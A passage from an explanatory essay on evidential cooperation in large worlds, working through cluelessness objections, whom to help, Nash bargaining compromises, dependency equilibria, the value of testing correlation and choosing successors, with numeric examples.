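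DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. He argues that impartial altruists' estimates are too imprecise to compare strategies, because they have to allow for the many relevant futures that people cannot even conceive of. This is a serious problem for ECL, because the agents who matter most may have minds and values that no human has imagined, but it affects other altruistic plans too. A later summary of the argument, *Cluelessness*, concludes that we understand the possible consequences of any two acts too coarsely for an impartial altruist to be justified in preferring one to the other.

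DiGiovanni's essay on ECL raises a different objection, suggesting that agents are probably much more correlated with those who share their values. If Alice were confident that the influence ratio was well above 3, the options would be comparable and she should defect. The options are incomparable only if her range includes ratios on both sides of break-even.

DiGiovanni quotes a critic who complains that under maximality "basically everything becomes permissible". He replies that this is true only if maximality, applied to total consequences, is the sole standard. Alice can still keep a promise, or refuse to do something obviously evil, for reasons that don't depend on effects across the universe. But such reasons may not help her choose between two harmless ways of spending a dollar.

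A forum essay, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues that maximality leaves out useful information even about consequences. The range of plausible estimates has no sharp edge, so an estimate near the edge should perhaps count for less than one in the middle. Suppose Alice's influence over her own side is vague and the ratio is between 1 and 3.5. Cooperating is better by up to $19.03 over most of that range and worse by at most $5.22 near the top. Under maximality she may do either, but if she is unsure whether 3.5 belongs in the range, she seems to have more reason to cooperate. This doesn't help much with a range of 1 to 10, where defecting is clearly better on many estimates far from the edge.

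*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops another response, in which a person sets aside the consequences she is clueless about. In one version, bottom-up bracketing, she ignores every beneficiary for whom it is indeterminate which option is better and adds up the effects on the rest. In the other, she looks for the largest sets of beneficiaries for which the comparison is determinate (Impartial Partially, *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, 2026).

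Bottom-up bracketing seems to favour defecting, at least if Alice treats each distant place as a beneficiary and doesn't know its inhabitant's values. Depending on the ratio, cooperating could raise or lower what she expects from each place, so she sets them all aside and considers only her own act, which is worth 97 cents more if she defects. But if her influence over strangers is fixed and she sorts distant agents by their values, cooperating definitely increases what she expects from each stranger and reduces what she expects from each agent who shares her values. She then can't leave anyone out, and the total is as indeterminate as before.

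### Acting as though ECL changed nothing

The critics who want Alice to act as though she had never heard of ECL accept the theory behind it. They treat ignoring ECL as the default, and think she should change course only if she is linked to a significant number of agents with different values, can find out what those values are and how common they are, and knows which acts would serve the resulting compromise better than her original plans.

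The critics mainly doubt the second condition, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to know what the linked agents value. They think that until someone meets that burden, Alice best serves the compromise by pursuing her own values.

Ignoring ECL by default leaves whatever acausal influence Alice has in place, so it doesn't avoid the speculative bet it seems to avoid. Under EDT, her decision to carry on as before is evidence that linked agents do the same. If her influence ratio is really 1 and cooperation works as in the million-agent model, defecting costs her $19.03.

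The default is therefore also a bet that the influence ratio is above break-even or that cooperating agents waste most of what they produce. In the million-agent model, if misunderstandings between agents destroy two thirds of the value, the multiplier falls from 3 to 1, and defecting is better at any ratio from 1 to 10. The critics may well be right about this waste, but their estimate of how well agents can help one another needs evidence as much as an optimistic one does.

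Another defence of the default is that Alice should act as though the universe were small and acausal influence didn't exist, because only then can she tell what to do. Some proponents of ECL reject this reasoning because it would justify many other uncomfortable bets. For example, someone confused about a policy's long-term effects could ignore them, however likely they were to matter.

If the options are incomparable, maximality permits the default without requiring it. Alice may have ordinary reasons to follow the default, such as existing promises or the time it would take to make a new plan. But the default depends on where she starts. If she had grown up in a community that already practised ECL, her default would be to cooperate.

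## Deciding whom to help and how much

Once Alice has decided to cooperate, she has to divide her help among the groups. Finnveden argues that she should help the agents who think they can influence her. It might seem more natural to give most of her help to the agents she has most influence over, since her choice is the best evidence about theirs.

### Helping those who can influence you

The two rules agree when influence is equally strong in both directions. To separate them, Finnveden describes three agents, Alice, Bob and Carol, who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's influence over Bob is 0.5, and so are Bob's over Carol and Carol's over Alice. None of them has any influence in the other direction. (Finnveden's list of figures gives Alice's influence over Carol as both 0.5 and 0, but the argument works only if the 0.5 is Bob's influence over Carol.)

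Which acts match depends on the agents' places in the circle. If Alice pays the person she influences, Bob's matching act is to pay the person he influences.

| Alice pays | Matching act for Bob | Expected gain from Bob | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, whom she influences | He pays Carol | $0 | −$1.00 |
| Carol, who influences her | He pays Alice | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | +$0.50 |

Alice would also like Carol to pay her, but nothing Alice does is evidence about Carol. If all three pay the person who influences them, each spends $1 and receives $3.

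Alice's influence over Bob therefore determines whether she should pay anyone, and it has to be above one third, as in the original dollar game. Carol's influence over Alice determines who should get the money. Alice wants Bob to help the people who influence him, because she is one of them, so she has to follow the same policy herself.

Finnveden compares deciding whom to help to trading in a market. If Alice can influence Bob, his help is worth more to her, as if she valued his goods more highly than other customers do. Both agents' goods go to the customers who value them most and have something to sell. By the same logic, Alice should favour agents who think she is likely to exist over agents she thinks are likely to exist.

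The rule fails if the chain of influence ends. Suppose Carol has no influence over Alice. Carol then influences nobody and has no reason to pay Bob. Bob can work this out, so paying Alice would give him no evidence that Carol will pay him, and he keeps his dollar. Alice can work that out too, so nobody pays. Finnveden thinks the rule needs a closed circle, which can be as small as two agents, or an endless line in which each agent influences the next.

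Agents in a line can sometimes cooperate as if they were in a circle, provided they don't know their positions. Suppose there are ten agents, and each influences the next with strength 0.5. If they know their positions, the last agent has no reason to pay because it influences no one, which removes the reason for the agent before it to pay, and so on down the line. But if they know only whether there is someone behind them to pay, nine have someone to pay, and eight of those nine also influence someone. Each of the nine can then expect to gain 8/9 × 0.5 × $3 − $1, or about 33 cents, by paying.

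This makes Alice's task harder with distant agents, because she has to estimate how much influence they think they have over her, as well as how much she has over them. The rule also assumes that the agents don't predict one another.

### A compromise that everyone pursues

Alice can't trace every circle in a large universe. Oesterheld suggests that cooperators should instead all maximise one compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their values:

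U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ measures how good an outcome is by the first group's values, and w₁ is the weight that group gets.

Treutlein supports this form with a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If a compromise ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every group does, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum with no negative weights. Treutlein also proves that all the cooperators need to use the same weights, at least if their contributions add up and the trade-offs between their values are smooth. If their weights differed, they could rearrange their efforts so that some groups gained and none lost.

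Using the same weights can still mean giving groups different amounts. In Treutlein's square-root model, each of two equally common types gives half its resources to the other at an influence ratio of 1, but only a tenth at a ratio of 3. The table shows the value Alice can expect for her own cause from four agents who follow her choice. Each agent has 100 units to spend, and x units produce √x of value. The ratio is 1 if two of the four share her values and 3 if three do.

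| How each agent divides the 100 units | Two followers share her values | Three followers share her values |
|---|---|---|
| All to its own cause | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| 90 to its own cause, 10 to the other | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| 50 to each | 28.3 | 28.3 |

At a ratio of 3, an even split is worse for Alice than not cooperating at all. Equal weights produce both compromises because they apply to what each group expects by its own estimates. With an influence ratio of 3 on both sides, the value an agent creates for its own cause counts three times as much in its group's expectations as the same value created for the other group's cause counts in that group's expectations.

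The number of agents in a group and their power matter too. Finnveden estimates the value of acting on a concern by multiplying the number of agents who share it, adjusted for their power, by their correlation with the person acting. Suppose ten times as many agents share Alice's concern about suffering as share her vision of a good future, but their correlation with her is only half as strong. Acting on the concern about suffering then gives her five times as much influence.

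Finnveden applies this to two groups of people who care about the far future, one mainly trying to bring about good things and the other mainly trying to prevent suffering. He thinks his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his, so he concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. If the evidence were equally strong for both groups, he would be equally inclined to help either. He adds that total effort should perhaps still be divided according to the number of ECL supporters with each set of values, with extra weight for values that are rarer on Earth than elsewhere.

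### Bargaining with agents one will never meet

To choose the weights, Alice has to compare values that have no common unit. Oesterheld suggests, among other options, rescaling each group's values so that they have the same variance. Treutlein objects that this can leave some cooperators worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In his example, one player can give up 1 unit to provide another with 3, and doing so raises the rescaled sum even though the first player gets nothing back.

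Treutlein prefers to treat the choice as a bargaining problem. In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Bob's values have diminishing returns, so y units spent on them are worth √(2y) to him. The second row below is an addition to his example and shows what happens if they maximise the total.

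| Agreement | Alice gives Bob | Bob gives Alice | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 3.16 |
| Highest total | 0.50 | 4.50 | 14.00 | 2.00 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 3.15 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

The highest total leaves Bob with less than he could get alone, so he has no reason to take part. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, instead maximises the product of the players' gains:

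(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

Here x₁ is what the first player gets under the agreement, and d₁ is what that player would get without one. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, so the solution benefits everyone whenever that is possible. The solution also doesn't depend on the units in which each player's values are measured. If Bob used a scale ten times as fine, every product would be ten times as large, so the same agreement would still have the largest product.

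Distant agents can't negotiate, but Treutlein thinks they might all independently choose the Nash bargaining solution because it stands out. It is the only solution that meets a few simple conditions, such as not wasting possible gains and not changing if the players lose options they wouldn't have chosen. Models in which people take turns making offers also lead to it. Treutlein notes that searches for academic work on it return more than ten times as many papers as searches for its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He admits that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first. The searches reflect only what human economists find natural, and distant agents may differ.

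Under the Nash solution, a cause gets more if more players support it. Suppose three players can share a surplus of one unit, and two of them have the same values. The Nash solution gives those shared values two thirds of the surplus, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them half.

Treutlein then extends the model to players who don't know one another's values or circumstances. He gives each type of player a probability and raises its gain in the product to the power of that probability, so common types count for more. In one example, where three quarters of players belong to one type, the compromise raises that type's expected value from 0.75 to 0.92 and the rarer type's from 0.25 to 0.39. The rarer type gains proportionally more because it has more potential partners.

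Finnveden's rule about whom to help also has a counterpart in this model. How much another type gains from Alice's help, in expectation, depends on the probability that type assigns to other players being like Alice. If one type assigns 20% and another 5%, the same help adds four times as much to the first type's expected value. Alice's own beliefs about how common those types are determine how much help she expects from them.

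### When a compromise is consistent with everyone's beliefs

An attractive compromise helps only if the players have a reason to carry it out. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own act. In the dollar game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to keep their money.

Treutlein therefore uses dependency equilibria, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which a player's beliefs about the others can depend on what that player does. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts that meets the following condition for each player. If the player has some chance of doing act a, then for every alternative b,

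expected value given a ≥ expected value given b

Some alternatives may have zero probability, which leaves the expected value given b undefined. The full definition avoids this by using a sequence of distributions that give every act positive probability and converge to the equilibrium.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that Alice and Bob both pay in the dollar game and a 1% chance that both keep their money. As in the game against her copy, Alice gets $2 if she pays and nothing if she keeps her dollar. This is also true at 99.9%, 99.99% and so on, so the limit, in which both certainly pay, is a dependency equilibrium.

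But both players keeping their money is also a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein generalises a result of Spohn's, showing that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. These outcomes include a great many compromises, among them the Nash bargaining solution if the players would otherwise each have pursued their own values. A dependency equilibrium shows that the beliefs needed for cooperation are consistent, but Alice still needs an estimate of her influence to have a reason to hold them.

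One of Treutlein's examples shows how doubts about other players' values affect the decision. There are two equally likely types. Cooperating produces 2 units for each type, while defecting produces 3 for one's own type and nothing for the other. If all the players' choices are perfectly linked, a player can expect the following:

| Number of other players | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
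| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 22 | 18 |

With only one other player, cooperation is not the better choice even though the link is perfect, because there is an even chance that the other player has the same values and would have served them anyway. With ten others, cooperation is better if a player's influence over the other type is above 0.6. In a very large population, the threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to a break-even ratio of 2.

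Treutlein assumes that all players start with the same probabilities for the various types and know that they do, which he considers unrealistic for humans. He also doesn't model uncertainty about which compromise the others will choose. Small errors about the players' values or options change the Nash solution only slightly, but players could aim for the same outcome and still choose incompatible actions.

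Suppose two players want to end up with 1 unit each, and each can produce any pair of values that adds up to 1. Player 1 produces 2 for herself and −1 for player 2, expecting player 2 to do the reverse. But player 2 produces half a unit for each of them. Player 1 ends up with 2.5 and player 2 with −0.5, which is worse for player 2 than the zero he would have without a compromise. Treutlein thinks such cases are rare, and that players facing one would probably settle on the even split.

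### Groups that would do better by leaving

Alice may also do better by cooperating with only some of the others. In another of Treutlein's examples (with the players renamed), Alice and Bob can each help the other two, but Carol can do little for them.

| Who cooperates | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three, using the Nash solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Only Alice and Bob | 5 | 5 | 3 |

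All three gain from the Nash solution, and Carol gains the most while contributing the least. But Alice and Bob would each gain more without her. Treutlein calls a compromise stable if no group of players can guarantee all its members more by leaving. If Alice's decision to exclude Carol is evidence that Bob does the same, the three-way compromise may never happen.

A smaller partnership sometimes harms those it excludes. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 5 by pursuing their separate projects, which also happen to benefit Carol, who gets 15. They could instead pursue a goal that only they share, which would give them 8 each and leave Carol with 5. No available outcome gives Alice and Bob 8 each and Carol 15. Any compromise must therefore either give Alice and Bob a reason to leave or make Carol worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

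Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists if the players' contributions are additive and any group that leaves must expect the remaining players to form whichever efficient compromise among themselves is worst for that group. He assumes that the remaining players don't make threats. He suggests measuring each player's gains from what they could get if the others responded this way, instead of from what they would get if nobody cooperated. Carol could then be worse off than without cooperation even though the compromise is stable, so we can't assume that ECL benefits every group.

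### Helping opponents

Some of the agents Alice could cooperate with may want things that she thinks are terrible. She might worry that cooperating would strengthen them.

Finnveden considers two factions competing for power on many planets. Supporters of each can spend resources on fighting the other faction or on something both want, such as preventing a catastrophe. If Alice, who supports one faction, chooses the shared goal, her faction loses some power on her planet. But her choice is evidence that supporters of the other faction elsewhere also choose the shared goal over fighting hers.

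Finnveden gives only the direction of this effect, but a simple model shows how large it could be. Suppose a dollar can either gain 1 unit for one's own faction at the other's expense or fund a project worth g units to each. Let s be the number of agents in Alice's faction who follow her choice in expectation, and o the number in the other faction. If they all fight, her faction gains s − o. If they all fund the project, it gains g(s + o). In a large population, she should fund the project if

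s/o < (1 + g)/(1 − g)

If she were neutral about the other faction's goals, its fighting would not make her worse off and the limit would be g/(1 − g). If the factions are equally large, s/o is the influence ratio.

| Value of the common project to each faction (g) | Limit on s/o if the other's goals are neutral | Limit on s/o if the factions are opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
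| 0.8 | 4.00 | 9.00 |

Opposition therefore strengthens the case for common projects, because an opponent who joins one also stops doing harm. It doesn't strengthen the case for giving opponents resources they can use as they like. Suppose members of each faction can spend $1 on their own goals or produce $3 worth of value for the other faction. If the other faction's goals are neutral by Alice's values, she should help it when s/o is below 3. If each dollar of value it gets does 50 cents of harm by her values, the limit falls to 1.4. If the factions want exactly opposite things, it falls to 1.

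So the worry is justified for some kinds of help. Finnveden advises the two groups concerned with the far future to help each other when they give up little by doing so, and to avoid acts that benefit their own values but considerably harm the other's. Alice also has no acausal reason to help a malicious group if nobody with its values would respond to the argument for cooperation.

### Help that most groups would welcome

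Alice can ask other humans what they want, support those who are already pursuing it and avoid conflicts with them. She has to rely on much more basic guesses about what aliens want. Finnveden suggests that they would probably prefer more space to less, and cooperative neighbours to ones prone to conflict.

A small benefit to many groups can be better than a larger gift to one. Suppose agents fall into 100 equally large groups, each with its own values. Alice can produce $3 worth of value for one group, or 4 cents' worth for each of 90 groups. If she has no idea which groups the agents linked with her belong to, the larger gift is worth an average of 3 cents per group, while the broad help is worth 3.6 cents.

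Targeted gifts are also risky, because linked agents tend to make the same mistakes. If Alice misjudges what distant agents value, the agents who reason as she does will probably misjudge it too. Their errors won't cancel out, so much of their help could go to the same wrong group.

Caring about aliens' access to space also makes human extinction less bad, since aliens might settle some of the space that humans would otherwise have reached. Finnveden estimates that about a third of that space would stay empty, or about a tenth if intelligent life might evolve again on Earth. If Alice gives the values of whoever settles the rest half as much weight as her own, extinction would still destroy between 55% and 67% of the value she expected from that space. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL justified giving random alien values more than half the weight of one's own, so he considers this effect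 minor.

Future people will know more about other civilisations' values, and they will decide directly how to use the resources of space. Finnveden therefore favours leaving them most questions about what humanity should eventually do. Alice can help by making them more likely to live in a healthy and philosophically competent civilisation, which he notes was already important without ECL.

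## Looking for evidence about correlation before acting

If Alice doubts her influence, she can investigate before deciding whether to cooperate. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Someone who investigates first can still do what she would have done anyway, and may discover a reason to do something better. Acausal influence complicates this, because agents linked with Alice will tend to investigate first when she does, and what they learn can change whether they help her.

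### Evidence that could change the decision

Finnveden finds that the ordinary advice holds when two agents are in the same position. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing the original dollar game, where the threshold for paying is an influence of one third, and each can run a test before deciding whether to pay. Each has an influence of 0.5 over the other if the result is "true" and 0.1 if it is "false". The table gives the value of testing for several starting credences.

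| Chance of "true" | Current influence | Pay without testing | Pay only if "true", before the cost of the test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | −$0.46 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 50% | 0.30 | −$0.10 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 58% | 0.33 | $0.00 | $0.29 | $0.29 |
| 80% | 0.42 | $0.26 | $0.40 | $0.14 |

The test is most valuable when Alice's current estimate is at the threshold. It would be worthless if both results left her on the same side of it, for example if one result put her influence at 0.9 and the other at 0.5.

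The same method works in the million-agent model. With 20% credence in the broad view of her influence and 80% in the fragile view, Alice should cooperate, for an expected value of about $6.10. If she and everyone linked with her could run a test to find out which view was true, they would cooperate only if it was the broad view, and her expected value would rise to about $7.03. The linked agents would also have to pay for the test, so its cost is best measured as a share of each agent's dollar. It would be worth spending up to about 13%, or about 18% with 90% credence in the broad view and 10% in the value-bound view.

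Suppose Alice starts out thinking "true" is 10% likely, while Bob thinks it is 50% likely. The test is then worth up to 5 cents to her and 25 cents to him. Both gain by testing if it costs less than 5 cents, but only Bob gains if it costs 15 cents. In that case, Finnveden doubts that testing would still be a matching act for them.

They might do even better by betting on the result. Suppose Alice pays if the test shows "true" and Bob pays if it shows "false". By her estimates, he becomes nine times as likely to have to pay. Even if her influence is only 0.1 in that case, the expected benefit of linking his policy to hers rises from 15 cents to 27, while her own expected payment stays the same. Bob expects to do as well as before. But one of them is probably mistaken, and people who bet readily on mistaken beliefs lose money.

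### The "no prediction" assumption

Finnveden's results depend on what he calls the "no prediction" assumption. Suppose Bob could make some observation O before he chooses. For any two acts X and Y open to Alice, her probabilities must satisfy

P(Bob observes O | Alice does X) = P(Bob observes O | Alice does Y)

Only Bob's own choice and its effects can tell him anything about what Alice is doing. So nothing he sees before choosing can help him predict her action or let him observe it directly. Finnveden also assumes that the agents' choices are linked only because the agents may be following similar algorithms.

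Without this assumption, an EDT agent can refuse free evidence, as in a variant of Newcomb's problem from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The agent may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor takes into account whether she will look. Once she has looked, she does better by taking both boxes, whatever she saw. If the predictor is 99% reliable, looking and then taking both boxes is worth about $11,000 under EDT, while taking only the closed box without looking is worth $990,000.

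Schwarz attributes the failure to an unmet condition of Good's argument. For an EDT agent, each possible observation must be equally likely whether she looks first or chooses without looking, no matter which act she would choose. Here an empty box is likely if she looks but unlikely if she takes one box without looking.

### Whose influence to test

When influence runs in only one direction, Alice has to be careful about what she tests. In Finnveden's circle, Alice can influence only Bob, Bob only Carol, and Carol only Alice. Each does best by paying $1 to send $3 to the person who influences them.

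Now suppose each of these three influences is independently either total or zero, with equal probability. Each player has three buttons that cost 10 cents each to press. Button a reveals whether Alice influences Bob, button b whether Bob influences Carol, and button c whether Carol influences Alice. Everyone commits to a complete policy before pressing any button.

| Alice's policy | Bob's matching policy | Expected cost to Alice | Expected gain from Bob | Net |
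|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol without testing | Pay Alice without testing | $1.00 | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Press a, and pay Carol only if Alice influences Bob | Press b, and pay Alice only if Bob influences Carol | $0.10 + $0.50 | 0.5 × 0.5 × $3 = $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Press c, and pay Carol only if Carol influences Alice | Press a, and pay Alice only if Alice influences Bob | $0.10 + $0.50 | 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 | $0.90 |

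Alice would do better not to follow the second policy, even if the button were free. The policy saves her an average of 50 cents, because she pays Carol only in order to influence Bob and can skip the payment when she doesn't influence him. But if she does influence Bob, he adopts the same policy and pays her only if he turns out to influence Carol. That halves what she can expect from him, which costs her 75 cents.

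Under the third policy, Bob refuses to pay only if Alice has no influence over him. In that case, her choice was no evidence that he would pay, so she loses nothing when he refuses. If Carol has no influence over Alice, Alice still saves the dollar she would have sent to Carol.

Testing the right influence can also make a bad deal worthwhile. If each influence had only a 20% chance of being real, Alice would lose 40 cents on average by paying without testing. She would lose 18 cents by pressing a and paying only if she influenced Bob, but gain 30 cents by pressing c and paying only if Carol influenced her.

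More thorough testing doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the odds are even again, and Alice presses both a and c and pays Carol only if both influences are real. Bob's matching policy is to press b and a and pay only if both of those influences are real. Alice's net gain is then 30 cents, compared with 90 cents if she presses only c.

Whether Alice should look also depends on whether she has already committed to paying Carol. In a draft of *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue for replacing the advice to look before acting with a weaker principle, that a rational agent should make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can freely do so. This includes the option of doing the same thing whatever the answer is. If Alice has already committed to paying, she can learn the result of button a and ignore it. If she hasn't, and she learns that she has no influence over Bob, she has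 no reason left to pay. A free look at the result would then reduce her expected gain from 50 cents to 25 cents, because Bob would look at his own button and respond in the same way.

Finnveden concludes that Alice should investigate who can influence her, and should care about her own influence over others only where it helps answer that question. He calls this "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it. It is less strange in practice, because the agents Alice can influence are often the ones who can influence her. If she discovers that aliens and humans reason about cooperation in much the same way, this is evidence that she influences them and that they influence her.

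### Evidence that keeps influence and evidence that destroys it

Some evidence changes Alice's estimate of her influence without predictably raising or lowering it. In the symmetric game with even odds, her influence over Bob is 0.3. The test will move it to either 0.5 or 0.1, which average to 0.3.

Finnveden proves that this holds for any test that satisfies the "no prediction" assumption. Take Carol's influence over Alice, and a test e that Alice could run:

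P(e true) × influence if true + P(e false) × influence if false = current influence

This is because Carol's probability that Alice pays, given that Carol pays, is an average over the two test results, weighted by how likely each result is if Carol pays. Her probability that Alice pays, given that Carol doesn't, is a similar average, weighted by how likely each result is if Carol doesn't pay. If Carol's act doesn't change how likely the results are, both averages have the same weights. Subtracting the second from the first then leaves the average of the two influences.

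Alice's own choice doesn't satisfy this condition. Suppose she has decided to pay and uses that fact to calculate how much influence Carol has over her. Given that Alice pays, she pays with probability 1 whether or not Carol does, so she calculates that Carol's influence is zero. She would get the same result if she had decided not to pay. If everyone in the circle reasoned this way, they would all conclude that nobody influenced them, and nobody would pay.

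Finnveden's tentative rule is that Alice can use any evidence except her own choice and the events it causes. Knowing the other agents' choices in advance would also reduce her influence over them, but the "no prediction" assumption already rules out such knowledge.

Alice can protect herself against some harmful information by committing to an action before she receives it. In the postal worker's version of the twenty-player game, players defect when they hear that nearly everyone else will. If they had all committed beforehand to cooperate whatever he told them, he would have had no defections to report.

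She can also learn too much about her bargaining position. Suppose either Alice or Bob will gain power, with equal probability. The winner can keep $10, or keep $6 and give the other $8. Before they know who will win, agreeing to share is worth 0.5 × $6 + 0.5 × $8 = $7 to each of them, compared with $5 if the winner keeps everything. If Alice learns that she has won before committing to share, she has no reason to do so, because Bob has nothing to give her and sharing would cost her $4.

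Finnveden compares such discoveries to learning what goods are worth in a market. If people find out who would benefit most from each good, the goods can go to those people and everyone can gain. But a discovery that only raises the value of one trader's goods and lowers the value of another's just redistributes bargaining power. For people who dislike risk, that is worse than no discovery. They might therefore do best to agree on everyone's bargaining power before they investigate anything else.

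### Choosing a successor

Alice could hand the later decisions to another person or a machine, or change how she will reason in future. Finnveden argues that an EDT agent would want its successor to help the agents that the original agent was correlated with when it chose the successor, and wouldn't want it to help others merely because the successor was correlated with them.

This differs from choosing an updateless successor. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. In the counterfactual mugging thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even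 after seeing tails, when paying can no longer benefit it.

Finnveden's example shows why an EDT agent might not want such a successor. Alice and Bob each choose a program to play for them in a prisoner's dilemma where each player can pay $1 to send the other $10. The options are a program that always defects and an updateless program that calculates expected value from its parent's original beliefs. If both parents choose the updateless program, Alice expects the two programs to make the same choice. But she thinks her choice of program is no evidence about which program Bob will choose or what it will do. She thinks he is equally likely to choose either program.

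If she deploys the updateless program, it treats its own cooperation as strong evidence that an updateless program on Bob's side cooperates too. There is a 50% chance that Bob has deployed one, so the program cooperates, because cooperating is worth about 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and defecting is worth about nothing.

From Alice's point of view, however, Bob's program will do the same thing whichever program she deploys, so there is already a 50% chance that it sends $10.

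| Alice deploys | Expected payment from Bob's program | Cost | Alice's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The updateless program | $5 | $1 | $4 |
| The defecting program | $5 | $0 | $5 |

She therefore deploys the program that defects. If Bob reasons the same way, they both get nothing, although two updateless programs would have earned them $9 each. The example assumes that the parents choose independently. If deploying the updateless program made Bob more than 10 percentage points more likely to deploy his, Alice should deploy it.

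A successor that followed its parent's old estimates would waste what it learned later. Finnveden thinks the parent would want it to keep investigating who could influence the parent at the time of the handover, and to change whom it helps accordingly. The successor should leave the parent's actual choice out of these estimates, because including it would reduce everyone's estimated influence to zero. He doesn't know exactly what algorithm such a successor would use.

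Ordinary EDT agents can't always arrange this. Suppose Alice will make her next decision tomorrow, using whatever correlations she has then. Today she wants to help agents who can influence her today, but tomorrow she will want to help those who can influence her tomorrow. Evidence about Carol is useful to her only if it bears on Carol's influence at both times. If it shows only that Carol can influence her today, she won't act on it tomorrow. If it shows only that Carol will be able to influence her tomorrow, then today she would prefer never to find out.

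People disagree about how firmly Alice should bind her successor. One view in the forum discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* is that information doesn't harm updateless agents, because they respond to it as their past selves would have wanted. This protects a successor from abandoning a good policy, but it doesn't make the past self well informed. Suppose Alice binds her successor to cooperate because she gives 20% credence to the broad view and 80% to the fragile one. If the value-bound view, which she never considered, turns out to be true, the successor will lose about $165 by cooperating. Alice would do better to bind her successor on some questions and let it revise its answers to others.

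### What to learn, what to decide and what to leave

Nobody has buttons that reveal acausal influence, but Finnveden suggests two kinds of discovery that could play the same role. Alice may know which algorithms are linked with hers but not which one Bob uses, in which case she can look for evidence about how he reasons. Or she may know all she ever will about both algorithms but not how to judge the link between them, and then she can reflect further. Finnveden warns that this second kind of uncertainty is logical or philosophical, and that standard probability theory handles such uncertainty poorly.

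Before investigating, Alice can work out which findings would change her decision. In a large population, these are mostly about the influence ratio. Evidence on whether that ratio is as high as DiGiovanni suspects is therefore more useful to her than a better estimate of how many civilisations exist, unless the population might be small enough for her own dollar to matter.

The safest evidence concerns how agents reason. Alice could study whether people with very different values use the same rules to judge links between decisions, or whether they come up with the argument for ECL independently. Counting how many people cooperate is riskier, because it can reduce her influence.

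If Alice is about to learn how powerful her side is, or what the agents linked with her have done, she should first decide how she will respond to each possible result. Deciding in advance helps only if she will stick to her decision, so she may sometimes have to avoid looking in order to keep a commitment.

Most questions about what distant civilisations want can probably wait, because future people will be better informed. For this reason, Finnveden asks in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* only whether anything needs doing urgently. If Alice waits, the agents who reason as she does will probably wait too, and the successors of all of them may make better guesses.

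But waiting can also waste a chance to cooperate. If her successors learn a lot about what other agents choose, they may lose so much influence that cooperating is no longer worthwhile. And if all the linked agents wait until they know which of them are powerful, the powerful ones may no longer have any reason to help the rest. Some proponents of ECL therefore think agents may need to make certain commitments early.

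Finnveden worries about commitment races, in which agents rush to bind themselves before others do and make unwise commitments they can't reverse. He also worries that people might learn too much too early. Careful thought might reduce both risks, and he suggests it could be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent.

Waiting also assumes that Alice's successors will be willing and able to take up the question. Some proponents think humans may have only a limited time to influence whether powerful AI systems practise ECL, because those systems could end up with goals their makers did not intend, or under the control of people with no interest in it. One reply is that decision theory has too many open problems for humans to choose a theory for such systems. On this view, humans should instead make the systems philosophically competent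 and let them work out decision theory before they make any high-stakes choice about ECL.
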